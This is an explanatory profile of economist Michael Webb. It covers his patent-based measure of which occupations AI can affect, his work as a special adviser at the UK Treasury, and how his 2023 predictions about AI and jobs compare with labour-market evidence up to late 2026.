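# Michael Webb: from research on AI and jobs to the UK government

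## Research at Stanford and DeepMind, 2014 to 2020: which jobs AI can affect

Michael Webb is an economist who built a measure of which jobs artificial intelligence can affect. He studied at Oxford and MIT, took his doctorate at Stanford, and worked for several years as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A post in the UK government followed, as a senior aide to Rishi Sunak, and by August 2023 Webb had left it to start a training organisation called Quantum Leap. (Another Michael Webb works on AI in education at Jisc, a British technology body for universities and colleges. They are different people.)

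In Britain, a *special adviser* is a temporary civil servant whom a minister appoints on political grounds and who normally leaves when the minister does. A *task* is one described piece of work within an occupation, such as interpreting tests to diagnose a patient. *Exposure* is how far the tasks in a job overlap with what a technology can do. A highly exposed job might disappear or might just come with better tools, and the exposure score alone doesn't show which.

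### The turn to AI

In a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Webb said he turned to AI at the start of his doctorate in 2014 (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes*, 2023). He had been spending time with people who thought the world was about to end, or at least that very big things would happen soon, and he decided that nobody could be studying a more important question. He said he had turned all of his research towards AI, though one well-known paper he co-wrote has a broader subject. In that paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort keeps rising while research productivity falls sharply. Maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

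Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Webb*, records that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended a grant of $76,318 for Webb's early project on tax policy during automation, "Optimal Transition to the AI Economy". Technological progress depends on human effort, and people generally make less effort the more the state taxes it. But as automation advances, less skilled people may need more redistribution, and if most people end up unemployed, the few who still work would have to fund all of it. Progress therefore seems to force governments to discourage further progress. Webb proposed to work out which path of taxes and subsidies would do best over the whole transition, since some paths might avoid this problem altogether.

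Webb later thanked the institute for its funding in his patent paper, which addressed the more basic question of whose work automation technology affects. It helps to know this before designing taxes for an automating economy.

Most of what he did at DeepMind is confidential, but he told Rodriguez and colleagues that it included an exercise in forecasting what AI would be able to do and when. The one detail he shared, from memory, was that in 2017 he asked DeepMind researchers when an algorithm would write an undergraduate-level essay on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, which had been the hardest assignment of his own degree. Everyone said it was decades away, around the 2040s. When he first got access to GPT-3, in 2020 or 2021, he typed in his old essay title and got back a passable essay. The anecdote bears on his own research because he built his measure of AI in the years when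 the people around him expected such progress to take decades.

### How the patent measure works

Earlier researchers had mostly judged a job's exposure to AI by asking experts or by studying a single occupation closely. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, instead compared the text of patents with job descriptions, because inventors have already thought about what their technology is useful for. For example, a patent for a method of diagnosing disease overlaps with a job description that mentions diagnosing conditions. A computer can count this overlap for every occupation in the economy.

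In his May 2019 draft, Webb first searched Google's patent database for titles or abstracts containing "neural network", "deep learning", "reinforcement learning", "supervised learning", "unsupervised learning" or "generative model". He found 16,485 AI patents. To apply the same method to older technologies, he ran separate searches that found about 1.37 million software patents and 114,496 robot patents.

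He then kept only the patent titles, since a title tends to state what an invention is for, while the rest of the document is full of technical detail. A parsing program picked out each verb and its direct object, so "Method for diagnosing diseases" became (diagnose, disease). Many titles, such as "Methods and apparatus for reinforcement learning", contained no such pair. The AI patents produced 8,264 pairs, about one for every two patents.

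Patents and job descriptions use different words for the same things, so Webb grouped the nouns using WordNet, a Princeton database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. An economist, for example, is a social scientist, a scientist, a person, and so on up to "entity". If nouns are grouped at the level of "person", (recognize, economist) counts as (recognize, person). Finer categories would keep more meaning, but job descriptions use such general nouns that going two levels finer than he did would have meant discarding over a quarter of the pairs from them. He reran the analysis at other levels and got similar results.

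Each grouped pair gets a score, which is simply its share of all the pairs in AI patent titles:

*score of a pair = occurrences of that pair ÷ occurrences of all pairs*

On the other side sits O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into written task descriptions. The same parser extracts pairs from those, typically 20 to 40 per occupation, and each pair takes the score of its match among the patents. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average:

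*exposure = Σ (task weight × sum of the task's pair scores) ÷ Σ (task weight × number of pairs in the task)*

The weights reflect how frequent, important and relevant each task is to the job, and they add up to one.

Take precision agriculture technicians, who come out as highly exposed. One of their 22 tasks is to analyse geospatial data to determine what soil quality, terrain, weather and the like imply for farming. The parser finds (analyze, datum) and (determine, implication). Pairs like the first make up 0.469% of all pairs in AI patent titles, and pairs like the second 0.837%. The task has a weight of 0.048. So it adds 0.048 × (0.469 + 0.837), or about 0.063, to the top of the fraction, and 0.048 × 2 = 0.096 to the bottom. Another task, keeping records, has almost the same weight, but its single pair scores zero, so it adds only to the bottom and drags the average down. Webb prints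 six of the 22 tasks, and running the sum over those six gives about 0.24%. (That figure is illustrative. The real score needs the other sixteen.)

A score of a quarter of one percent is meaningful only when compared with other scores, so Webb rescaled the scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one across occupations.

The example also shows how coarse the matching is. The pairs (identify, site) and (identify, area) both score 0.234, presumably because WordNet puts the two nouns in one category. The pair (determine, implication) presumably scores high because inventors write patent titles about determining abstract things, such as similarity or relevance, so it could score high even if nobody had patented a way to work out what soil conditions mean for a farmer.

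### What the scores showed

Exposure to robots was highest in low-wage jobs, and exposure to software was highest in middle-wage jobs. Exposure to AI rose with pay until near the top of the scale, then fell. Webb put the peak around the 90th percentile of occupational wages in the May draft, and in the 2023 interview he recalled it as the 88th. The curve is a smoothed average, so this small difference is unimportant.

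Power plant operators, chemical engineers, logistics managers, fraud analysts and astronomers scored high for exposure to AI. Chief executives, baristas, fitness trainers, flight attendants and university professors scored low. Webb explained the difference by what machine learning algorithms needed at the time: plenty of recorded examples or a good simulator, a measurable goal, and electronic controls they could operate. These are all present in running a power plant but mostly missing in leading a team.

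He also compared the scores with standard measures of how routine an occupation is. He defined software as carrying out steps that a programmer has written down. AI had an exceptionally strong link with non-routine analytical work, and all three technologies had weak links with interpersonal work. The five routineness measures together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in AI scores, so many occupations do not fit these patterns.

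Up to this point Webb had measured overlap and declined to make forecasts. He wrote in May that the results "should thus not be taken as predicting automation or job losses". Astronomers, for example, probably scored high because AI is a useful tool for them. A diagnostic algorithm might replace doctors, help them, or push them into different work.

Webb's rewritten *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, dated November 2019 and last revised in January 2020, adds a historical test. He scored occupations for their exposure to industrial robots and to software, and found that employment and wages had declined in highly exposed occupations over the relevant periods. He then applied the fitted relationship from those two cases to the AI scores to forecast AI's effects.

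Webb therefore predicts that AI will reduce 90:10 wage inequality, the gap between a worker near the top of the pay scale and one near the bottom, but leave the top 1% unaffected. If exposure to AI lowers wages and peaks near the 90th percentile, workers there will lose ground to those at the bottom, who have little exposure. The very highest earners also have little exposure.

Webb's inequality forecast assumes, as he states openly, that the historical pattern of long-run substitution will continue, so that AI will affect analysts roughly as robots affected factory workers. The best argument against this assumption is in his own May draft, where he wrote that economists did not yet understand well why a technology replaces labour in one case and complements it in another, and that there was probably no simple mapping from an invention to its final effect on jobs. Two past technologies are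 weak evidence against that argument. A reader who doubts the assumption can reject the forecast and still accept the finding about where exposure lies, which seems to measure something real.

### The Brookings report

Webb's measure quickly reached policy readers through the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He shared his scores with Brookings, which used them in a report published on 20 November 2019, *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019). The report combined the scores with data on employment, industries and places. Of the 769 occupations Webb had analysed, 740 had at least one match with AI patent language. Market research analysts scored 3.03 standard deviations above the average job and sales managers 2.77 above, while restaurant cooks scored 1.37 below it. Among large metropolitan areas, San Jose was the most exposed and McAllen, Texas, the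 least.

This nearly reversed the finding of Brookings's own earlier study, which had grouped robots, software and AI together and found that low-paid workers faced the most disruption. The exposed workers were now men, people in mid-career, and graduates in well-paid analytical jobs. However, farming, fishing and forestry had the highest average score of any occupational group, and factory production ranked above business and finance.

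Muro and colleagues pointed out that exposure to AI doesn't necessarily mean job losses. Image recognition affects just two of the 29 tasks that O*NET lists for radiologists, so the number of radiologists might even rise. They sorted jobs into high exposure (18% of US employment), medium (34%) and low (48%), and concluded that the coming disruption looked "relatively confined". Their scores can't support that conclusion, because they are centred on zero and so measure exposure only relative to the average. Some jobs will always fall below the average, however powerful the technology becomes, and the 18% depends on where Muro and colleagues set the cutoff for high exposure.

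Brookings' web summary, *What jobs are affected by AI?*, wrongly describes workers with bachelor's degrees as "more than five times as exposed" as those who stopped at high school. The averages for the two groups are 0.21 and 0.04, both measured in standard deviations from an arbitrary zero, so their ratio has no meaning. The same comparison with people who never finished high school, whose average is 0.00, would require dividing by zero. The gap between workers with bachelor's degrees and those who stopped at high school is 0.17 of a standard deviation, which is fairly small.

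Brookings' follow-up commentary, *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, treats Webb's table of verbs and nouns as "something of a Rosetta Stone" for AI's capabilities and infers a lot from pairs like (predict, behavior) and (determine, risk). The verbs in that table are the most frequent ones, but Webb picked the nouns by hand to illustrate a range of uses, so the commentary is partly an interpretation of his choice of examples.

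Trade press coverage of the findings left out most of the caution. TTNews' *AI Poised to Impact High-Skill US Jobs, Including Finance* opened with the line that AI "is coming for America's high-paid professions".

### How well the measure holds up

The case for using patents is that filing one costs $10,000 or $20,000, as Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues, so an inventor files only when fairly confident that the idea will work. He thinks of the patent record as a pooled forecast by thousands of specialists with something at stake, made some years before firms adopt the technology. That seems better than asking people who know little about automation. But paying the fee shows only that somebody thought the idea worth protecting, not that employers will use it. The method also counts titles, so a trivial patent weighs as much as an important one.

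The method's other advantage is that anyone can check it against the past. The evidence is decent, though a little thinner than it first looks. The software scores reproduce the main findings of a classic 2003 study by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, and individual results make sense. For example, parking attendants are rated as exposed to software and barbers are not. For AI itself, Webb compared his scores for lawyers with a detailed manual study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy. The two agreed on 95.4% of tasks, weighted by the time lawyers spend on them. That is impressive, but Remus and Levy were also assessing likely future effects, so the comparison shows only that two forecasts match for one profession.

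Webb concedes that the scores are noisy for particular jobs and says that averages over groups are safer. The noise seems visible in the Brookings figures, where computer programmers score 1.96 and web developers −0.07. A gap of two standard deviations is hard to believe for such similar jobs.

The bigger problem is that the scores predate GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce code). Inventors had filed few patents on that kind of work before 2020. In 2023 Webb called these models "a completely different thing" from the AI of 2018. The theory behind his scores is also dated. It assumes that an algorithm needs recorded examples of each task, but a model trained on general text avoids much of that need.

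Webb compares his findings with those of *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. Instead of using patents, they had human labellers and GPT-4 read task descriptions and judge which tasks GPT-4 could help with or take over. Webb says their graph of exposure against pay is "basically exactly the same" as his.

That claim is about a single curve of average exposure by pay, and he gave no statistic for the match. The two measures rank individual jobs very differently. Webb's most exposed occupations included clinical laboratory technicians, optometrists and taxi dispatchers, while the other measure's, as he reports them, were interpreters, journalists, poets, mathematicians and court reporters. The measures are also less independent than they seem, because both start from O*NET's task descriptions. They do support each other on the broader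 finding that AI exposure is concentrated in white-collar work, but Webb's scores are a poor guide to a particular job's exposure to language models.

Other economists have tended to use his scores alongside rival ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, whose corresponding author is David Autor, uses three indices, including Webb's, to identify the work AI can do, because each is based on different assumptions about AI's capabilities.

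More recent measures start from what people do with AI. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) scored occupations using records of how people use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, used those scores alongside Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known pre-chatbot estimates to look back at how US occupations fared between 2019 and 2024. Usage data avoid the weakness of patents because they record what people do with AI rather than what inventors hope it will do. But one company's assistant attracts users from particular jobs, and its records can't reveal much about a power plant that runs on another kind of AI. Usage records also can't show how AI might be used before people adopt it, which was the reason for using patents.

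## Adviser to Rishi Sunak, and the decision to leave government

Webb last revised his patent paper in January 2020, and two months later he was working at the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry. A table of special advisers that the Treasury gave to the public inquiry into COVID-19 lists him as "Chancellor's SpAd" from 23 March 2020 to 6 June 2022. He started on the day Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, announced the first national lockdown. Rishi Sunak had been Chancellor of the Exchequer, the minister who runs the Treasury, for less than six weeks.

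### What the records show

Rodriguez and colleagues introduced Webb as a former "senior aide to Rishi Sunak". Sunak was Prime Minister by the time the interview came out in August 2023, so a listener could easily assume that Webb had worked for him in that role. Webb's remark about sitting "in number 10 or whatever" (10 Downing Street, the Prime Minister's office) gives the same impression.

A simpler explanation is that Webb worked in a unit shared by Downing Street and the Treasury, so he could work for the Chancellor and still truthfully describe himself as being at number 10. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2021* (2021), which covers everyone in post on 30 June 2021, lists him as one of six advisers in the "Joint No10/HMT Economic Unit", with Johnson and Sunak as their joint appointing ministers. The arrangement dated from February 2020, when Sunak's predecessor,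 Sajid Javid, resigned rather than dismiss his own advisers and accept a team shared with Downing Street.

Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that the job "sounds fancy, but it was at the bottom", which seems too modest. He was one of only nine advisers in government in the highest of the four pay bands, and his salary of between £110,000 and £114,999 was in the same bracket as that of Sunak's chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith.

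Webb had left by 30 June 2022, and the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2022* (2022) does not list him. Sunak had eight advisers at that point. Sunak resigned as Chancellor five days later and became Prime Minister in October. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2023* (2023) shows that all eight were working for him in Downing Street by the following March, and it does not list Webb as one of his advisers. These lists are yearly snapshots and cover only special advisers, so they can't rule out a short spell between two lists or another kind of post, but they contain no sign that Webb ever worked for Sunak as Prime Minister.

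The other official records contain little about Webb. HM Treasury's *Meetings attended by HMT special advisers* (2022) lists a "nil return" for his meetings with the media between July and September 2021, and HM Treasury recorded the same for October to December. Most of his colleagues also had nil returns, since talking to journalists was mainly the media advisers' job.

None of these records shows how Sunak's team came to hire Webb, an economist from Stanford and DeepMind, or whether he applied, knew somebody or was approached. They may have wanted him because he had co-written a well-known paper on why research was getting less productive and Sunak's department was about to decide how much to spend on research, though this is a guess.

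### A brief in which AI was one item

HM Treasury's table gives only his job title. The details of his brief come from the podcast's introduction, which presumably relied on Webb's own account. Rodriguez listed the economic response to COVID, artificial intelligence, the science budget, higher education, start-ups and venture capital, setting up a research funding agency called ARIA, visas for talented people, and "many other policy areas". This was a big change for Webb, who had devoted his doctorate to AI, because AI was now one subject among many and can't have been the most urgent during a pandemic.

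Webb wasn't necessarily responsible for everything on the list. Sunak announced the furlough scheme, under which the state paid most of the wages of employees who had no work to do, on 20 March 2020, three days before Webb started. Webb may have worked on how the scheme developed, but he can't have been behind the original decision.

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public body that funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure. It is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, and has more freedom than ordinary research funders in how it spends its money. Sunak promised at least £800 million for such an agency in his Budget of 11 March 2020, before Webb's appointment. Webb was at the Treasury for most of the design work and when Parliament passed the law creating ARIA in February 2022. He had left by the time it formally came into existence in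 January 2023.

Only one of the three visa routes opened while he was an adviser. The Global Talent visa, for leading researchers and other people of exceptional ability, opened in February 2020, before he became an adviser. The High Potential Individual visa, which lets recent graduates of top foreign universities come to Britain without a job offer, opened on 30 May 2022, a week before he left. A route for skilled workers joining fast-growing companies followed that August.

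Webb may well have influenced ARIA's design and the two later visas, but how much is very hard to judge from outside, because advice to ministers is mostly private and large numbers of officials worked on the same policies. Special advisers also cannot authorise spending themselves. In the inquiry document, HM Treasury matched the main COVID schemes to the senior officials whose teams led them, and left the advisers' contributions blank. The evidence falls well short of showing that Webb "set up ARIA", and he did not claim in the interview that he had.

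### How much AI research does the government fund?

The one concrete story Webb told about AI in government was about trying to find out how much AI research the UK government was funding. The reply took three months, and he described it as a good attempt given the data available but nowhere near what he would have needed to make a good decision.

The number didn't exist because nobody had gone through the grants and labelled each one as AI or not. Several research councils and other funding agencies hand out the money, each with its own application system. The records were all digital, but labelling them required people to read them.

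Webb thought that language models would change this completely. A senior person could ask the question and immediately get the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of hours of careful reading. He expected the effect to reach well beyond research grants. In a large organisation, information reaches the top through layers of reports, and at each layer somebody summarises it and makes it look a little better than it is. Middle managers get some of their power from controlling what their superiors see. Webb thought that power would shrink if the person at the top could query a model that had processed every customer service chat, provided somebody had set the model up properly.

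He is right about the reading, which language models can now do cheaply. But the lack of an agreed boundary for "AI research" also contributed to the delay. It is unclear, for example, whether to count a cancer project that uses a neural network to sort images, or a statistics grant whose methods later turn out to be useful for machine learning. Webb had faced the same problem with patents and settled it by choosing six search terms, which was reasonable, though six different terms would have given a different total. A model can apply a definition to 50,000 grants, but somebody still has to choose the definition, and that choice could easily double or halve the total.

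The point about middle managers is also weaker than it sounds, because people who know that a model will read their records have a reason to write them with the model in mind. Some of the polishing that now happens in reports would then happen earlier, in the records themselves, where it would be harder to spot.

Still, the anecdote shows a gap in AI policy between 2020 and 2022. The government was writing a national AI strategy, but an adviser in the top pay band could not find out how much it was already spending on AI.

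### The talent shortage

Webb's experience with government strategies eventually led him to leave. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that he had worked, sometimes closely and sometimes at the edges, on the national strategies for AI, quantum technology, space and innovation, and on the Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. He noticed that "pillar one, paragraph one, clause one" of nearly all of them was that the country needed more people with the right expertise, whether in companies, laboratories or the government itself.

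That is a bit of an exaggeration. The government's Innovation Strategy, published in July 2021, has business as its first pillar and people as its second. The pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because civil servants write these documents after consulting the industry concerned. Industries almost always say they need more skilled workers, and asking for more talent is uncontroversial.

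The salaries companies offered are better evidence of the shortage, at least for AI. Webb said a researcher could earn at least ten times as much at a company like DeepMind as at a university, and employers don't offer that kind of premium for people who are easy to find.

To get more people with advanced skills, Webb first looked to immigration, which he called the "easy" part. Ministers can make it simpler for such people to move to Britain. But there are only so many of them and every other rich country wants them too, so he concluded that Britain would have to train far more of its own. He meant people with expertise at master's level at least, and often at doctoral level or beyond. He therefore held a series of meetings with vice-chancellors, who run the universities.

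He came away with two complaints. One was that the universities often no longer had the expertise. In fields like AI, the leading work had moved to company laboratories, and many of the best academics had gone with it about ten years earlier, drawn by the pay and the far greater resources. The universities had also lost people who could have taught the next generation.

The other complaint was that academics largely govern their own universities. Space is limited, so training more computer scientists can mean that another department has to take fewer students. According to Webb, a professor of English literature has to agree to teach fewer English students so that computing can grow, and "believe it or not, that generally doesn't happen".

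As evidence, he said that Oxford had accepted about 300 undergraduates to read English the previous year and about 30 to read computer science. He added that Cambridge's course on natural language processing, the branch of AI that ChatGPT came out of, had 15 places a year and relied on a textbook from 2008, before deep learning became the dominant approach in the field.

Webb was speaking from memory ("I believe these numbers are correct"), so his figures shouldn't be quoted as official statistics. Even if they are right, they prove less than he wanted. The Oxford figure leaves out students on joint degrees, such as mathematics and computer science. More importantly, it counts undergraduates, but he had just said that the shortage was of people with master's degrees and doctorates. Even if Oxford admitted ten times as many computing undergraduates, it would take years for any of them to become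 researchers. The Cambridge example is a single course, and the class may be small on purpose if the course is advanced. An old textbook on the reading list is a bad sign, but lecturers in a fast-moving subject often teach from recent papers.

A vice-chancellor could also object that Oxford and Cambridge are odd examples. They are old, collegiate and unusually slow to grow, and most British computer scientists study somewhere else. Universities did expand where the government was willing to pay. From 2020 it funded universities across England to teach master's courses in AI and data science to graduates of other subjects. That is fairly close to what Webb was asking for, although a one-year conversion course probably doesn't produce the kind of expert he had in mind.

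His first complaint holds up better than his second. If most of the people who understand a technology have left for industry, moving student places between departments won't achieve much, because there are too few people left to teach the extra students. But a new training organisation outside the universities would have the same problem, since it has to find teachers in the same market and can't match DeepMind's salaries either. To succeed where universities had failed, it would need to train experts using much less of the existing experts' time.

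### Quantum Leap

Webb said that, after "banging my head against these thousand-year-old immovable brick walls", he had decided it would be easier to leave government and build something new than to stay and try to persuade other people to fix the problem. The new organisation would start with AI, and AI safety in particular, because he thought the most important talent shortages were there. In the conversation he called it a secret project and gave no details. By the time the episode came out, 80,000 Hours had named it as Quantum Leap, described its aim as radically speeding up how people acquire expertise, and told listeners that it was hiring. His account of the talent shortage was therefore partly a recruitment pitch. That is no reason to dismiss it, but it may explain why he was so critical of universities.

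Webb's explanation for leaving is believable, but it is the only one available. The timing supports it slightly. Everyone still on the team lost their post when Sunak resigned on 5 July 2022, but Webb had left a month earlier, before anyone could be sure this would happen. Given where his eight former colleagues ended up, he probably also gave up a good chance of working for a Prime Minister.

More than a year passed between his departure and the interview, and there is little record of how he spent it. There is even less about what he did after the interview. *Learning Engineer*, an undated job advert on the recruitment site Built In, describes a company called Quantum Leap with four employees, which was building "the world's best system for rapidly acquiring expertise" and planned its first programmes on large language models and AI safety. The advert doesn't mention Webb, but the company's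 name and purpose match those of his organisation so closely that it is almost certainly the same one. Built In gives the founding year as 2024, although the organisation was already recruiting in August 2023. It may have registered as a company later, or the site may have the date wrong.

It is unclear whether those programmes ever ran, how many people they trained, or whether Quantum Leap still exists in December 2026. Webb's more recent appearances mostly come from other people reusing his earlier work. Economists still use his exposure scores, and a later podcast compilation, 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, replays his 2023 argument against the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, far above anything in history.

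## The 2023 interview on AI and jobs, and how its claims stand in late 2026

By his 2023 interview, Webb had good reason to distrust forecasts of what AI couldn't do, because GPT-3 had written his Foucault essay about two decades before his DeepMind colleagues expected it. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that this happened in 2020 or 2021, but OpenAI didn't release the model he named, text-davinci-003, until November 2022. His colleagues were badly wrong on either date, even though Webb considered them some of the most optimistic people in the field.

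Webb concluded that AI could easily surprise him again by advancing faster than he expected. AI's capabilities have kept advancing quickly. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the length of tasks a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. But Webb's main argument was that the economy would change much more slowly than the technology.

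### Why he expected no sudden mass unemployment

Webb asked Rodriguez to imagine that automation cuts a household's monthly grocery bill from £400 to £50. Farm workers, lorry drivers and food processors lose their jobs. But every household has £350 more to spend each month, perhaps on restaurant meals or a therapist, and that spending employs other people. If everyone bids for a nicer flat instead, rents go up and landlords have the money to spend. Farming provided 90% of American jobs in 1790 and provides 1.7% today, and the other 88% of workers found other work.

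Webb called it "an iron law of economics" that the money has to go somewhere. That is true, but nothing guarantees that it will go to things people make. It did in the past because each machine could do only a few kinds of work. If AI can also do the therapy, some of the £350 will go to whoever owns the computers. Webb answered that even if AI automated 90% of cognitive tasks, people would still want other people to look after their children and elderly parents, and ageing countries are already short of carers. He may well be right, but that is a prediction about what people will prefer and pay for.

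Automation can also raise employment in the industry it affects. Cash machines reduced the number of staff each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened so many more branches that total branch staff rose. Whether employment rises depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which is how strongly the quantity people buy responds to price.

A made-up example shows how strong the response has to be. Suppose labour is 80% of a product's cost and automation halves the labour needed for each unit. If the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 40%. Employment then holds steady only if sales double. With a constant elasticity ε, that requires:

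*(1 ÷ 0.6)^ε = 2, so ε = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.36*

Customers would have to spend 20% more on the product in total, because they would buy twice as much at 60% of the old price. At an elasticity of 1, they would spend the same as before and buy two thirds more, and a sixth of the jobs would be lost. At an elasticity of 2, employment would rise by 39%.

Webb thought that employers whose workers became more productive could either keep them and produce more or cut staff. If GPT-4 made salespeople five times as productive, he said, most chief executives would choose five times the revenue over a smaller sales team. But a care home owned by a private equity firm might get twice as much work from each nurse and dismiss half of them. The sales example seems too optimistic, since rival companies would have the same tool and there are only so many customers.

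He also argued that an occupation can shrink without many people losing their jobs, through *natural wastage*, where people leave and the employer doesn't replace them. Half of McDonald's staff leave within six months, he said, so if the company automated its restaurants it could stop hiring and would have no employees within a year. (At that rate a quarter would still be there, but his argument still holds.) He had seen something similar in British manufacturing. As he remembered the figures, the number of 55-year-olds working in it rose between 1990 and 2010 while the number of 25-year-olds fell by 90%, as experienced people kept their jobs and young people went into other work.

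This works only if automation is slower than staff turnover. If a tenth of an occupation's workers leave each year, halving the workforce takes more than six years, even with no hiring.

Webb made an exception for older workers in towns with one large employer. When that employer closes, their houses lose value, they can't afford to move, and there is no comparable job nearby. He said people who lose their jobs in big plant closures often take a lasting pay cut of about 25%. He hoped language models would do less of this damage because he suspected office work was mostly in cities, though he hadn't looked into it carefully.

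The history of American telephone operators, most of whom were young women, suggests that the exception is too narrow. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities whose telephone exchanges switched to machines at different times. Later generations of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew, as Webb's argument predicts. But the women who were already operators were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working, even though they were young and lived in cities.

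### Young workers and layoffs since 2023

Three years on, Webb has been right that there would be no sudden mass unemployment. The American job market is weak but far from collapse. The unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). That rate makes the job market look slightly better than it is, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the labour force shrank by 178,000. Sellers (2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, adds that revisions reduced the job gains of earlier months.

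Employment among young workers has changed in a way the averages don't show, though. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to language models, using ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors, not Webb's patent measure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

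The gap comes from reduced hiring, as young people became less likely to leave exposed jobs. This is very close to the natural wastage Webb described, but it looks less benign than it did in the interview, where he said young people see that an industry is shrinking and choose a better one. In the payroll data, employers seem to have hired fewer young people, and other occupations didn't fully make up for it. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment grew in every older age group.

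Economists disagree about whether AI caused this. Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. The rise also tracked interest rates, and once they accounted for those, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more. In LinkedIn profiles, they found that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates.

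Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates are a poor explanation for such a disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In their payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Unemployment claims are poorly suited to detecting people who never got a first job, as Frank and colleagues acknowledge.

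The more serious doubts come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own checks. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points. For 2022 to 2024, a large national survey shows a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. AI probably explains some of the decline, especially since the decline is steepest in jobs where people use AI to do tasks outright and not just to help with them. But the 19% figure describes the clients of one payroll company and is not an estimate of AI's effect.

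The evidence for Britain is much thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found British firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, mainly of juniors, the same pattern as in America. The report also cites research on freelancers, who have no employer to keep them on while colleagues retire. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, writers' monthly earnings on one online platform had fallen by 5.2%.

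Layoffs have so far been a smaller part of AI's effect on jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI, against 319,000 extra construction jobs from building data centres. The layoff count starts in May 2023, so it averages about 5,000 a month, and October 2026 added only about 1,200, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. The count could overstate AI's effect, because some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or understate it, because companies don't announce the people they decided not to hire. The construction jobs last only while the data centres are being built.

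A recession would be a much harder test of natural wastage. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). If they do so again, the calm since 2023 is partly due to the lack of a recession. Goldman regards the wave of AI layoffs as delayed and expects employers to keep hiring and firing very little for another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). Among people who have already lost jobs, those aged 35 and over are suffering most (Lichtenberg, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, 2026). Webb was therefore right to worry about older workers, but they may be at risk even outside one-employer towns.

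### How quickly the economy adopts a technology

Natural wastage takes time, so much of Webb's optimism depends on slow adoption. He said that electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption, counting from 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. In 1990, computers and software still made up about 2% of America's capital stock. These comparisons depend heavily on the starting date, and Webb wasn't sure why economists use 1971.

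His most striking example was AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which took about 90 years to replace the operators who connected calls by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, confirm that figure. Almon Strowger invented mechanical switching in 1889, and AT&T converted its last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. But Webb was wrong that the number of operators peaked in 1920. The telephone industry had about 140,000 that year and nearly 190,000 in 1930.

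More importantly, the 90 years include about three decades when the machines weren't good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no real savings and no better service. It installed its first dial telephones in 1919, and by 1940 dial had reached 60% of its system. Once the technology worked, AT&T took about 20 years to convert most of its network, which is a less comforting precedent than 90 years.

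Webb's explanation of the delays is more accurate than his dates. Besides connecting calls, telephone operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were lost, so replacing operators also meant changing the telephone numbers, handsets, directories and accounts. In a small rural exchange, a machine replaced too few people to be worth its cost.

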